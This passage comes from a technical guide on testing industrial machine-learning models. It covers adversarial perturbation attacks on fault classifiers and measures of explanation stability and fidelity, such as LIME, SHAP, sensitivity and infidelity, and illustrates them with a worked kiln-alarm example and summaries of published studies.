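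| Defence | Random shifts, limit 0.015 | PGD, limit 0.30 | Worst of the six attacks, limit 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Autoencoder | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Quantisation | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Distillation | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training with quantisation | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

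Distillation had the highest accuracy both under slight noise and under the PGD attack, but it works by masking gradients. The substitute attack, which doesn't need the network's own gradients, reduced its accuracy to 26%, which is worse than with no defence. If a supplier reports results for only one gradient attack, this weakness could stay hidden.

Only adversarial training withstood every attack, but it lowered accuracy on unperturbed data from 90% to 77%. The researchers favour the combined defence, which was 89% accurate on unperturbed data and resisted most attacks, but not PGD. They chose the defences' settings using this network, which may make the defences look more effective than they are, although adversarial training was also the strongest defence for the recurrent network.

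Adversarial training with a single perturbation limit of 0.1 did not protect a network from attacks with limits of 0.05 or 0.2. The one-step attack used in that training moves readings by the full limit, so the network had learned to handle changes of that exact size but not smaller ones. Every perturbation within 0.05 is also within 0.1, so a network that fails at 0.05 can't be robust at 0.1. Testers should therefore try several limits and treat a failure at any of them as a failure at every larger one.

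### Bearings, single variables and fuel cells

High accuracy on ordinary data doesn't prevent these failures. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan (2021) attacked six networks that classify bearing vibrations as normal or as one of nine faults. Every network was more than 99% accurate on test data, but PGD changed each one's label in an average of 92% to almost 100% of attempts.

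The perturbations were not small, though. By Chen and Yan's figures, the PGD perturbations had between an eighth and a quarter of the signal's energy, or roughly a third to a half of its amplitude. If they measured this after scaling the signals to run from 0 to 1, the perturbations were even larger relative to the signal's variation, because the constant offset counts as signal energy. The one-step attack succeeded less often, in 66% to 98% of attempts, but it used much less energy, so the results don't show how much better PGD is at the same strength.

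Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder than causing any wrong label. PGD succeeded in 0% to 31% of attempts on five of the networks, and in 97% on the sixth, which lacked a normalisation step that the more robust networks had. For maintenance, the dangerous error is labelling a damaged bearing as normal. Chen and Yan say it is reasonable that attempts to cause this error rarely succeed, since some faulty signals look very different from normal ones. A success rate for "any wrong label" can therefore overstate the risk of missed faults.

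An attacker may be able to reach only one instrument. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) limited their search to changing one variable. On the Tennessee Eastman data, the search succeeded almost as often as the most effective gradient attack of its kind, which changes all the variables, and on steel-plate fault data it succeeded more often. The search also chose the variable so that the altered samples would not stand out in the two-dimensional plots people use to inspect such data.

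Changing one variable alters the fewest inputs possible, but the change may have to be large. Setting off the kiln alarm takes a change of 0.71 process standard deviations when only $T_1$ changes, compared with 0.40 when all three readings change. A one-variable search is also a sensible test for ordinary instrument faults.

Hu and colleagues searched for failures in a model that forecasts a fuel cell's voltage, which maintenance staff can use to estimate the cell's remaining life. Their data came from about 1,020 hours of operation on a test bench. Their population search keeps a set of candidate perturbations, alters them at random, and favours those that cause large errors while staying close to the original readings. After each round, it clips the perturbed readings to their physical ranges.

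In the illustrated example, changing the readings by at most 0.03 on the model's normalised scale lowered the model's $R^2$ from 0.995 to 0.484. This means its typical error rose from 7% to 72% of the voltage's standard deviation. An engineer would still have to convert this error into hours of remaining life to decide whether it exceeds the tolerance.

Hu and colleagues define the minimal perturbation, but their program fixes a limit on its size and searches for the largest error, so 0.03 is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation for that example. Repeating the search at smaller limits would tighten the bound. They acknowledge that their physical limits may not capture the full complexity of real operation. These limits also apply to each reading separately, so they allow impossible combinations. The search needs only the model's outputs, but Hu and colleagues choose its starting points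 partly by gradient, so someone without access to the model's gradients would have to choose them another way.

### Explanations from robustness bounds

A minimal perturbation already explains something, because it names the readings that changed. Fel and colleagues turn robustness bounds into an attribution with a method called EVA. They first measure how close the best perturbation within a limit can bring the model to another label. For a neighbourhood $B$ and a predicted label $c$, this *adversarial overlap* is

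$$\mathrm{AO}(B) = \max_{\delta \in B,\ c' \ne c}\ \bigl[f_{c'}(x + \delta) - f_c(x + \delta)\bigr],$$

where $f_c$ is the model's score for label $c$. If it is negative, no perturbation in the neighbourhood changes the label. The importance of an input, or a group of inputs $u$, is how much the overlap falls when the perturbation has to leave $u$ alone:

$$\mathrm{EVA}(u) = \mathrm{AO}(B) - \mathrm{AO}(B_u).$$

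For the kiln, the overlap is the highest score within the limit, minus 1. At a limit of 0.40 the highest score is 1.00. Holding $T_1$ at 210 lowers it to 0.64, holding $T_2$ lowers it to 0.80, and holding the flow lowers it to 0.96. The attributions are therefore 0.36, 0.20 and 0.04.

Here $T_2$ gets a substantial value, whereas LIME and SHAP both gave it zero for the same case. EVA looks for the worst change instead of averaging over changes in both directions, so the effects of $T_2$ can't cancel. With the limit at 0.20, however, the thermocouples can't move more than 4 °C apart, and $T_2$ gets zero again. An engineer should therefore base the limit on the faults expected at the plant.

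The exact overlap is hard to calculate for a network, so Fel and colleagues use verification to get an upper bound on it. They describe EVA as the first explanation method guaranteed to cover its whole set of perturbations. The guarantee applies to each bound, but an attribution is the difference between two bounds, so it can be too high or too low if one bound is looser than the other.

In practice, tighter bounds seem to make explanations more faithful to the model. On images of handwritten digits, the tightest of four verification methods gave an average overlap of 1.55, compared with 4.58 for simple intervals. Its explanations scored 0.428 for faithfulness, compared with 0.222 for simple intervals. However, one method in between had tighter bounds than simple intervals and a slightly lower faithfulness score.

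EVA took 1.3 seconds to produce 500 explanations for the digits, while a method that relied on repeated attacks took 335 seconds. Full verification was impractical for a large photograph classifier, so Fel and colleagues estimated the ranges in the earlier layers by sampling and verified only the rest, which gives up the guarantee. They tested EVA only on images, so its performance on sensor data is unknown. A small network with a few dozen sensor inputs looks promising because verification is easiest there, but the engineer would need access to the network's internals.

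## Checking whether the explanations can be relied on

Suppose LIME's explanations show the flow raising the kiln's score one day and lowering it the next, for almost the same readings. The engineer needs to know why the explanations differ before acting on either. *Explanation stability* is the degree to which an explanation stays the same for nearby inputs or repeated runs. It is fairly easy to measure, but a stable explanation can still be wrong, so the engineer also has to check it against the model's outputs.

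### Finding out why an explanation changed

There are three common causes, and the engineer can test for each by varying one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling in the explainer | The random seed, which determines the samples | Input and model |
| A changed input | The input, by a realistic amount | Model and random seed |
| A retrained model | The training run | Input and random seed |

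LIME draws new samples each time it runs. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that its coefficients can therefore differ between runs in size or even in sign. If LIME's samples for the kiln's examined case (readings of 210, 210 and 60, with the alarm silent) vary as much as the plant does in normal operation, the flow's coefficient should be 0.02. With 100 samples, its standard error is about 0.015, so it comes out negative in about 9% of runs. With 5,000 samples, the standard error is 0.002 and the sign is almost never wrong.

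Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples should halve the spread between runs. If the spread doesn't shrink, something else is causing it. Gradients and exact Shapley values with a fixed reference involve no random sampling, so repeated runs of either should agree exactly.

If the software doesn't let the user fix the seed, the engineer can run the explainer several times at each of two inputs and check whether the explanations differ more between the inputs than between repeated runs at the same input.

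Retraining can change an explanation a lot while barely changing the predictions. Suppose retraining the kiln alarm replaces $0.04\,(T_1 - 200)$ with $0.02\,(T_1 - 200) + 0.02\,(T_2 - 200)$. In normal operation the thermocouples nearly agree, so the two versions' scores typically differ by only about 0.06. In the examined case both versions give 0.6, but the gradient for $T_1$ falls from 0.04 to 0.02 and the gradient for $T_2$ rises from 0 to 0.02.

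Each explanation is correct for its own version of the alarm. The thermocouples' gradients add up to 0.04 in both versions, so reporting them as a group would give operators an explanation that stays the same after retraining. But it would hide how the alarm responds when one thermocouple drifts, so the engineer should keep the separate values for fault analysis.

### Measures of explanation stability

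Write $e(x)$ for the explanation of the prediction at $x$, as a list of attributions. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, give the formulas for two measures that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Maximum sensitivity* is the largest change in the explanation within a distance $r$ of the input, and *average sensitivity* is the mean change over $n$ random neighbours:

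$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|e(x') - e(x)\|, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \|e(x^{(k)}) - e(x)\|.$$

In the kiln example, we use the gradient as the explanation and change both thermocouple readings independently and uniformly by up to $r$ °C. For the case being explained, the gradient is 0.04 for $T_1$, 0 for $T_2$ and 0.02 for the flow. With $r = 3$, the gap between the thermocouples can't exceed 6 °C, so the explanation never changes and both measures are zero.

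With $r = 4$, the gap between $T_1$ and $T_2$ can reach 8 °C. Once $T_1$ is more than 6 °C above $T_2$, the gradient becomes 0.14, −0.10 and 0.02. It changes by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.14$, which is the maximum sensitivity. Only 1 neighbour in 16 has a gap above 6 °C, so the average sensitivity is about 0.009.

Software usually estimates the maximum from random neighbours too. With ten neighbours, there is a probability of $(15/16)^{10}$, or about 52%, that all of them miss the jump and the software reports a maximum sensitivity of zero. Reducing that probability below 5% takes 47 neighbours. Testing the four corners, where each thermocouple reads 4 °C high or low, is quicker here because two of the corners have a gap of 8 °C. Random sampling gives only a lower limit on the maximum sensitivity, so the report should say how many neighbours the tester used.

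Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's *local Lipschitz estimate*, from 2018, divides the change in the explanation by the distance to the neighbour:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|e(x') - e(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}.$$

The estimate is large when a small change of input changes the explanation. On the kiln, the nearest readings with a different gradient have $T_1$ up by 3 °C and $T_2$ down by 3 °C, a distance of 4.2 °C, so the estimate is 0.033. If the thermocouples already read 210 °C and 204.1 °C, a gap of 5.9 °C, the distance falls to 0.07 °C and the estimate rises to 2.0, although the gradient changes by the same amount in both cases. The estimate has no upper limit near such a change in gradient, so a pass threshold is hard to choose.

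All these numbers depend on the units of the attributions. If the kiln's gradients were per process standard deviation instead of per °C, the maximum sensitivity would be 1.4 instead of 0.14. Before comparing two explainers, the engineer should put their attributions on the same scale.

*Rank agreement* avoids the problem by comparing only the order of the inputs. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which for $d$ inputs without ties is

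$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i q_i^2}{d\,(d^2 - 1)},$$

where $q_i$ is the difference between input $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Ranked by absolute size, the kiln's gradients at the case put $T_1$ first, the flow second and $T_2$ last. When $T_1$ is more than 6 °C higher, $T_2$ moves up to second place and $\rho$ is 0.5. When $T_2$ is more than 6 °C higher, it takes first place and $\rho$ is −0.5.

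Ranking the signed values instead gives the order $T_1$, flow, $T_2$ both at the case and when $T_1$ is more than 6 °C higher, because $T_2$'s value falls from 0 to −0.10 and still ranks last. The correlation is therefore 1, even though $T_2$ has gone from having no influence to having the second-largest.

### Infidelity

An explainer that assigned zero to every input would be perfectly stable and tell the operator nothing. So would one that always printed the same list of inputs from the manual. A stability score therefore needs a companion that checks the explanation against the model. *Infidelity*, also from Yeh and colleagues, does this by using the explanation to predict how the output will respond to random perturbations $\delta$:

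$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Bigl[\bigl(\delta^{\top} e(x) - [\,f(x + \delta) - f(x)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The first term is the change the explanation predicts, the bracket is the change that actually happens, and a lower value is better. The formula uses effects per unit of input rather than contributions, so SHAP values have to be divided by each input's difference from its reference. For the kiln, with the plant's averages as the reference, this turns SHAP values of 0.4, 0 and 0.2 into 0.04, 0 and 0.02, the same as the gradient.

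The table compares three explanations for thermocouple changes of up to 4 °C. The LIME row uses exact coefficients, with samples that vary only by sensor noise.

| Explanation | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity | Infidelity at the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.14 | 0.009 | 0.0004 |
| LIME | 0.11 | 0.023 | 0.0004 |
| Zero for every input | 0 | 0 | 0.0090 |

The all-zero explanation is the most stable, but its infidelity is more than twenty times that of the others. Whether LIME or the gradient is more stable depends on the measure. LIME averages over its samples, which turns the gradient's sudden jump into a gradual change. As a result, LIME's explanation has a smaller maximum change than the gradient's but a larger average change.

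Infidelity can be high even when the attributions are the best available. With changes of up to 10 °C, the gradient's infidelity is 0.16. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.4, as large as the whole margin before the alarm sounds. No other set of attributions would do better, because no straight line can fit the disagreement term. The engineer needs a different kind of explanation, such as a counterfactual or the rule itself.

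### When an unstable explanation is right

The jump in the kiln's gradient is a real feature of the model. With readings of 214, 206 and 60, the changed explanation predicts that lowering $T_2$ by another degree will raise the score by 0.10. Running the alarm confirms this, as the score rises from 0.96 to 1.06 and the alarm sounds. An explainer that smoothed out the jump would score better on stability but hide the main danger in these readings, which is how sharply the score responds to a further drop in $T_2$.

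When the explanation changes between two nearby inputs, it makes sense to run the model at both and check whether each explanation predicts the response there. If both do, the instability is a warning about the model, and the input belongs in the robustness tests, but if one doesn't, the problem is in the explainer.

Sometimes the engineer knows in advance that the explanation shouldn't change. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider neural networks whose output stays exactly the same under a group $G$ of transformations, such as shifting a heartbeat recording in time. If the recording shifts, the attributions should shift with it. They score this by the average

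$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \cos\bigl(e(g\,x),\ g\,e(x)\bigr),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. In one of their examples, a network gives a photograph of a T-shirt exactly the same probability before and after a transformation, yet a gradient version of SHAP highlights different parts of it.

Here the instability is clearly a fault of the explainer, because the network treats the two inputs alike. The test could be useful for vibration classifiers, whose output shouldn't depend on when a window starts. It requires a model that really is unaffected by the shift, and Crabbé and van der Schaar's framework excludes plain tables of readings like the kiln's.

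### Testing the measures on random explanations

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested whether maximum and average sensitivity can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They set up two cases in which they considered the right answer known. For a perfect explanation, they trained a decision tree on 50,000 synthetic images of simple shapes and read the importance of each pixel from the path an image takes through the tree. For a worthless one, they used separate random numbers for the explanation and the prediction.

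| Measure | Perfect explanations | Random explanations | Value expected for random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.000 | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.000 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

They conclude that the measures are unreliable because random explanations scored almost as well as perfect ones. That is a fair warning about the software as they ran it, but the formulas alone don't explain the result. They drew the random explanations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so two independent draws of a single pixel differ by 1.1 on average in absolute value. For an image with $n$ pixels, the Euclidean size of the difference is about $\sqrt{2n}$. A score of 0.01 is far smaller than either value, which suggests that the software rescaled something. Dividing by the Euclidean size of an image with typical pixel values of 130, for example, would give about 0.011.

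Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the result to the neighbourhood, which they say admits only samples whose prediction is close to the original. Their own formulas limit the distance between inputs, not between predictions, so this explanation doesn't fit either. The expected value of 1.0 is also doubtful, since neither measure has an upper limit.

The perfect scores also need careful interpretation, because an all-zero explanation would have scored 0.000 too. A correct explanation doesn't have to be perfectly stable, as the kiln's gradient shows, so a measure would not have failed by giving a correct explanation a score above zero.

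Engineers should calibrate a stability measure before using it to choose an explainer. They can run the same software on random attributions and on a model simple enough to explain by hand. If an explainer scores 0.02 and random attributions score 0.01, the stability score gives little reason to choose that explainer.

### How the choice of neighbours changes the score

A stability score also depends on which inputs count as neighbours. Vascotto and colleagues compared two ways of generating them for tabular data. The simpler adds independent random noise to every numerical input and occasionally changes a category. Their alternative keeps the neighbours close to the recorded data, in the following steps:

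1. Group the validation records into clusters of about ten, and represent each cluster by its *medoid*, the record nearest its centre.
2. Find the cluster to which the case belongs, and pick one of the five medoids nearest to that cluster's own at random.
3. Move each numerical reading a small fraction of the way towards that medoid $x^M$:

$$x'_i = (1 - \alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,x_i^{M}.$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is random and averages 5% by default. Vascotto and colleagues generate 100 neighbours and discard any that the model labels differently from the original case. They then compute Spearman's correlation between the case's explanation and each remaining neighbour's, and average the results. They tune the settings to keep at least 95% of the neighbours.

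The medoid-based neighbours gave higher stability scores on average, but a higher score isn't evidence of a better neighbourhood. Vascotto and colleagues take the result as confirmation because they had decided in advance that neighbours close to the data should score higher. On the kiln, the scores differ because the medoid-based score measures something different.

Suppose the chosen medoid reads 220, 219 and 62. Moving 5% of the way towards it gives 210.5, 210.45 and 60.1, and the thermocouples still agree closely. Neighbours like this practically never open a 6 °C gap, so the gradient stays the same and the score is 1. Independent changes of up to 4 °C give a score of 0.94. The medoid-based score shows that the explanation is stable as the kiln moves through its usual conditions, while the other measures how it behaves when the instruments err separately. An engineer explaining a possible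 sensor fault needs neighbours with independent changes, even though they depart from the records.

Both kiln scores are above 0.80, the default threshold that Vascotto and colleagues suggest. That threshold doesn't suit every dataset. On a mushroom dataset, only 5 of the 400 test points passed it, even though three networks had classified all the training records correctly. Vascotto and colleagues also removed strongly correlated inputs before training. Doing that for the kiln would mean discarding a thermocouple, which would make it impossible to detect a disagreement between thermocouples.

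To check the scores without knowing the true explanations, Vascotto and colleagues trained three networks of similar accuracy on each dataset. They expected the networks to disagree more often about points with unstable explanations. On a dataset of home-loan applications, the networks disagreed on 44% of the unstable points and 18% of the stable ones. On a dataset of dried beans, the figures were 4.4% and 4.7%, so the score did not help predict disagreement there. Medoid-based neighbours gave the best separation on five of the seven usable datasets and random ones on the other two, sometimes by small margins.

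The choice of neighbours matters most for rare events, which in a plant are usually faults. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) explained a network that predicts frost in Poland from eight weather variables. Only about 1% of the records are frost events. Switching to random neighbours lowered the stability scores more for frost than for ordinary days. With medoid-based neighbours, the average scores for frost were as follows:

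| Explainer | Average rank agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.977 | 0.023 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.893 | 0.084 |
| Layerwise Relevance Propagation | 0.768 | 0.157 |

All three work backwards through the network's internals. Layerwise Relevance Propagation sometimes returned zero for every input, so the inputs could not be ranked to compute the rank correlation. DeepLIFT's explanations were very stable, but the network they explained was often wrong. Its F1 score for predicting frost was 0.51 on the test data (F1 combines missed events and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

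These figures favour DeepLIFT for an engineer who has a similar network and access to its internals, which DeepLIFT requires. They don't show how DeepLIFT compares with LIME or SHAP, because both studies excluded those methods, citing earlier evidence that they are unstable.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, applied the same score to three kinds of model. The nearest-neighbour classifier had the least stable explanations on average. But each kind of model had its own explainer, and only the neural network used DeepLIFT, so the difference in stability could be due to the model or the explainer.

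### LIME, Kernel SHAP and ablation on 32 datasets

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares explainers that work without access to a model's internals. It tests LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time with its average. The tests cover 32 datasets and three types of model (logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost).

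For each dataset, the researchers chose up to five cases per class that all the models got right and five that all the models got wrong. They estimated sensitivity from 20 slightly perturbed copies of each case. On the kiln, 20 neighbours within 4 °C would still all miss the jump 28% of the time. The researchers also measured *faithfulness*, which is close to 1 if the inputs with the largest attributions also change the output most when perturbed.

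The table gives the range of the averages across ten bands of model accuracy, for right and wrong predictions together:

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.63 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| Feature ablation | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.02 to 0.64 | 0.5 to 12.8 |

Pereira and colleagues describe LIME as the most stable of the three but low in faithfulness. Its settings may explain both results. LIME used a width of only 0.1, so with dozens of inputs nearly every sample would get almost no weight. The linear fit also penalised large coefficients, and with so little weight on the data, the penalty would pull them all towards zero. The result would resemble the all-zero explanation, which is stable because it contains so little. This is a reason to check LIME's width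 before trusting its stability. The study doesn't show how LIME would perform with a better width.

Kernel SHAP's instability may be partly sampling error. It used 200 samples, while the datasets had 93 inputs on average and the largest had 1,776. An engineer who prefers SHAP should increase the number of samples until repeated runs agree before measuring how the explanation changes when an input changes.

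Feature ablation looks best on faithfulness, but Pereira and colleagues point out that this measure perturbs inputs much as the explainer does. On the kiln, such a measure could give a perfect score to the earlier misleading result, in which covering $T_1$ appeared to have no effect. A second test, which removes inputs in order of importance and tracks the prediction, found little difference between the three explainers. Ablation also had the worst extreme values, with a maximum sensitivity of 72.6 in one group. Since it uses no random samples, those values must come from the models or from the neutral values it substitutes.

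In several groups, LIME's average sensitivity is higher than its maximum (0.134 against 0.132 in the lowest accuracy band), which is impossible if both come from the same perturbed copies. Ablation also had lower average sensitivity than LIME in half of the groups. The large gap between LIME and Kernel SHAP is probably reliable despite these problems, but smaller differences may not be.

Explanations of wrong predictions were about as stable as explanations of correct ones, so an operator can't treat a stable explanation as a sign that the alarm is correct.

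### Necessity and sufficiency on oil and gas prospects

An attribution can also be tested by asking what the input does to the decision. An input's value is *necessary* for a decision to the extent that changing it, with everything else fixed, changes the decision. It is *sufficient* to the extent that putting it into cases with the opposite decision produces this one. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, turn these into scores by counting:

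$$\text{necessity}_j = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{label}(x^{(k)} \text{ with } x_j \leftarrow a_m) \ne \text{label}(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

$$\text{sufficiency}_j = \frac{1}{RK}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{label}(x^{(k)} \text{ with } x_j \leftarrow x_j^{(r)}) = \text{label}(x^{(r)})\bigr].$$

The first formula substitutes $n$ new values $a_m$ for input $j$ in each of $N$ cases. The second copies the value of input $j$ from each of $R$ reference cases into $K$ cases that had the opposite label. Both need only the model's outputs.

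In the kiln case examined here, each reading is varied uniformly by up to two process standard deviations in either direction. Changing $T_2$ alone sets off the alarm for 50% of the values, changing $T_1$ alone for 40%, and changing the flow alone for none. $T_2$ is therefore the input most necessary for keeping the alarm off, although its LIME and SHAP scores were both zero. The results depend on the range, as they do for every method here. With a range of one standard deviation in either direction, changing $T_1$ alone sets off the alarm for 14% of the values and changing $T_2$ alone for none.

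Sufficiency can be tested on three records in which the alarm sounded, with values of 222, 222 and 60; 225, 224 and 52; and 210, 199 and 60. Setting $T_1$ to 210, its value in the silent case, does not stop the alarm in any of them. In the two hot records it opens a large gap between the thermocouples, and in the third $T_1$ is already 210. Setting both thermocouples to 210 stops the alarm in all three. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume independent inputs. When instruments measure the same thing, the engineer should change them together as well as separately.

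Chowdhury and colleagues studied the problem of deciding where to drill for oil and gas. Seismic surveys sometimes show patterns that suggest oil or gas, and experts grade those patterns for each prospect. The data covers more than 200 drilled prospects, with 35 attributes each. The researchers trained four classifiers to predict whether a well would succeed, and used LIME and SHAP to rank the attributes for 101 test cases. They reasoned that the top-ranked attribute should be the most necessary and the most sufficient, and that necessity and sufficiency scores should both decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

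SHAP's rankings matched the sufficiency scores well for all four classifiers, but necessity was less consistent. For naive Bayes and the weighted vote, the second-ranked attribute was more necessary than the first under both LIME and SHAP. These failures are hardly independent, because naive Bayes has five of the seven votes in the weighted vote. Both explainers passed the test for the random forest, which had classified its training data perfectly but was right on only 72% to 75% of new prospects. A good score there shows only that the ranking fits the model, which may not reflect the geology.

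The test is also stricter than it needs to be. Chowdhury and colleagues average each attribute's necessity over many cases, then check whether the attributes that rank first in individual cases have high averages. But an input such as the kiln's $T_2$ can be decisive in one case, when it fails, and rarely matter in others. Duplicated evidence is a separate problem, because neither half of the crack that crosses two patches is necessary, but an explanation that ignored both would be useless.

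Chowdhury and colleagues recommend using several explainers and choosing the combination of explainer and model that suits the task. Necessity is the more relevant score for an operator asking what would have prevented an alarm, and on this data it gives no clear reason to prefer SHAP to LIME. The sufficiency results favour SHAP for a maintenance team asking which reading would be enough to produce the same decision elsewhere, though only on one dataset. Neither score requires LIME or SHAP, so when a model has only a few inputs, the engineer can calculate both scores directly and use the attributions as a cross-check.

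## What local results show about the whole system

Suppose the supplier of the kiln alarm has run every test described so far and wants to write in the contract that the alarm is robust to sensor faults. The tests covered particular readings, artificial changes to them, and one version of the alarm running by itself, while the contract would cover whatever the kiln, its instruments and later versions of the software produce over several years. To justify the claim from these tests, the supplier has to assume that the altered readings resemble real ones, that attributions predict how the alarm will respond, that the tested cases represent the operating domain, and that the results will hold for the next version and for the plant around it.

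### Altered inputs that the plant would never produce

A common way to measure an input's importance is to shuffle its values between records and see how much the model's error grows. Hooker and Mentch (2019) object in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling creates records unlike any in the training data. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, for example, it will have to make predictions for pregnant men. In the kiln data, shuffling can pair $T_1$ from a hot hour with $T_2$ from a cool one. The model then has to *extrapolate*, which means making predictions where it had little or no training data.

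Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others that had the same effect on the output, and often above one with a larger effect. Linear regression ranked them correctly.

In a simpler simulation, the output depended on only one of two correlated inputs. A random forest learned this where it had data. Elsewhere its predictions also changed with the irrelevant input, so shuffling that input made it look important. The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), adds in its subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model either predicts the shuffled input from the other inputs or is retrained to replace the original model.

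Hooker and Mentch exempt gradients and LIME from the objection because both stay close to real cases. That is fair for gradients, but LIME makes large changes to text and images by deleting words or greying out patches. Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, compared LIME's altered documents with the nearest training documents for 717 test cases. In every case, a statistical test distinguished 20 altered documents from 20 training documents.

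They got the same result for 188 photographs, but that comparison is less informative because it compared altered copies of one photograph with different photographs of the same class. The two sets would differ even if every alteration were realistic. A large enough sample also makes small differences detectable, so the test doesn't show how much harm the alterations do. Rahnama and Boström found that the surrogate fitted the model worse as the difference grew, but only in some cases.

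In *LIME*, a master's dissertation at the Polytechnic of Porto, Pereira (2024) describes a YOLO network (a common type of object detector) that looked for defects in photographs of fabric. It made wrong detections on the images that LIME had altered, which led to poor explanations. The covered patches may have looked like defects, as a black square can on a weld. Pereira proposes choosing the *background*, the fill that replaces hidden patches, and compares how well the detector works with different ones. If the fill looks like clean fabric, the explanation also has a clear meaning, because it shows what the detector would report if that patch had no defect.

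### Making perturbations realistic

*Conditional sampling* replaces an input with values that occur alongside the other readings. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) point out that simple versions can still produce impossible values. One version predicts the input from the others and then shuffles the prediction errors between records. Their method instead converts each input to a normal distribution by rank, shuffles the errors on that scale, and converts back, so no value can fall outside the recorded range.

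They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the originals if the inputs have a *Gaussian copula*, meaning that the inputs are jointly normal after the conversion. Another of their methods needs the same assumption, and a third moves each reading only within a narrow bin, as ALE does. The kiln's healthy readings meet the copula assumption because they are already jointly normal, but readings from a plant with separate heating and cooling modes might not.

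Another remedy is to fill in the hidden part of an image with a generative model. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object that this is slow and that a plausible-looking image may still differ from the training data. The generative model may also use the visible half of a crack to redraw the hidden half.

Qiu and colleagues also reject a simple filter that discards unrealistic samples, because the threshold is hard to choose and every sample that passes counts equally. Instead they give each altered image an *inlier score* between 0 and 1:

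$$w = \frac{h - h_{\text{grey}}}{h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{grey}}},$$

where $h$ measures how closely the altered image resembles the nearest class, $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the value for the original image, and $h_{\text{grey}}$ is the value for a completely covered one. Results outside the range become 0 or 1. They then multiply the classifier's probability by $w$.

Multiplying the classifier's probability by the inlier score $w$ can make a patch seem important when it has no effect on the probability. For example, if covering a patch leaves the probability at 0.9 but lowers $w$ from 1 to 0.5, the adjusted output falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Using $w$ as a sample weight in LIME's linear fit, without changing the probability, would avoid this.

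### Why realistic shouldn't mean healthy

These remedies all use recorded data to determine what is realistic, and most of a plant's records come from working instruments. On the kiln, the readings of two working thermocouples differ by more than 8.3 °C about 0.3% of the time, but this rises to 72% if one of them has drifted by 10 °C.

A filter that rejected the rarest 1% of disagreements between healthy sensors would discard every gap above 7.3 °C. In the examined case (210, 210 and 60), a fault in $T_2$ alone sets off the alarm only when the gap reaches 10 °C. The filter would therefore discard every input in which that fault causes a false alarm, and the tester would report that none had occurred.

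Conditional sampling has nearly the same effect. The table keeps $T_1$ at 210 and the flow at 60, and draws $T_2$ in three ways:

| Source of the $T_2$ values | Draws that set off the alarm |
|---|---|
| All normal readings of $T_2$, whatever $T_1$ was | 52% |
| Normal readings of $T_2$ when $T_1$ reads 210 | 0.04% |
| A $T_2$ that has drifted 10 °C low in a kiln at 210 °C | 50% |

The first and last figures are close only by coincidence, since shuffling does not account for drift. But an engineer who switched from shuffling to conditional sampling for realism would conclude that $T_2$ almost never matters.

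Whether extrapolation spoils a result depends on the question. The model's answers in regions without data are worthless for learning about the kiln, and Hooker and Mentch are right to exclude them. But an engineer who wants to know what the installed software will do when a thermocouple fails needs those answers, because the software will produce them in the plant. They may be arbitrary, which is a good reason to check them before a failure.

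An unrealistic input is better defined as one that the plant and its sensors could not produce, even with faults. The tester can start from a healthy record and add faults of the sizes found in calibration notes. By this definition, a 10 °C disagreement between thermocouples belongs in the test, but a grey square on a photograph of cloth belongs only if the camera can lose a block of pixels.

A model can behave differently on probes than on real data, even when the probes are realistic. If the plant has records of actual faults, the tester should run those through the model too.

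### What an attribution says about a change

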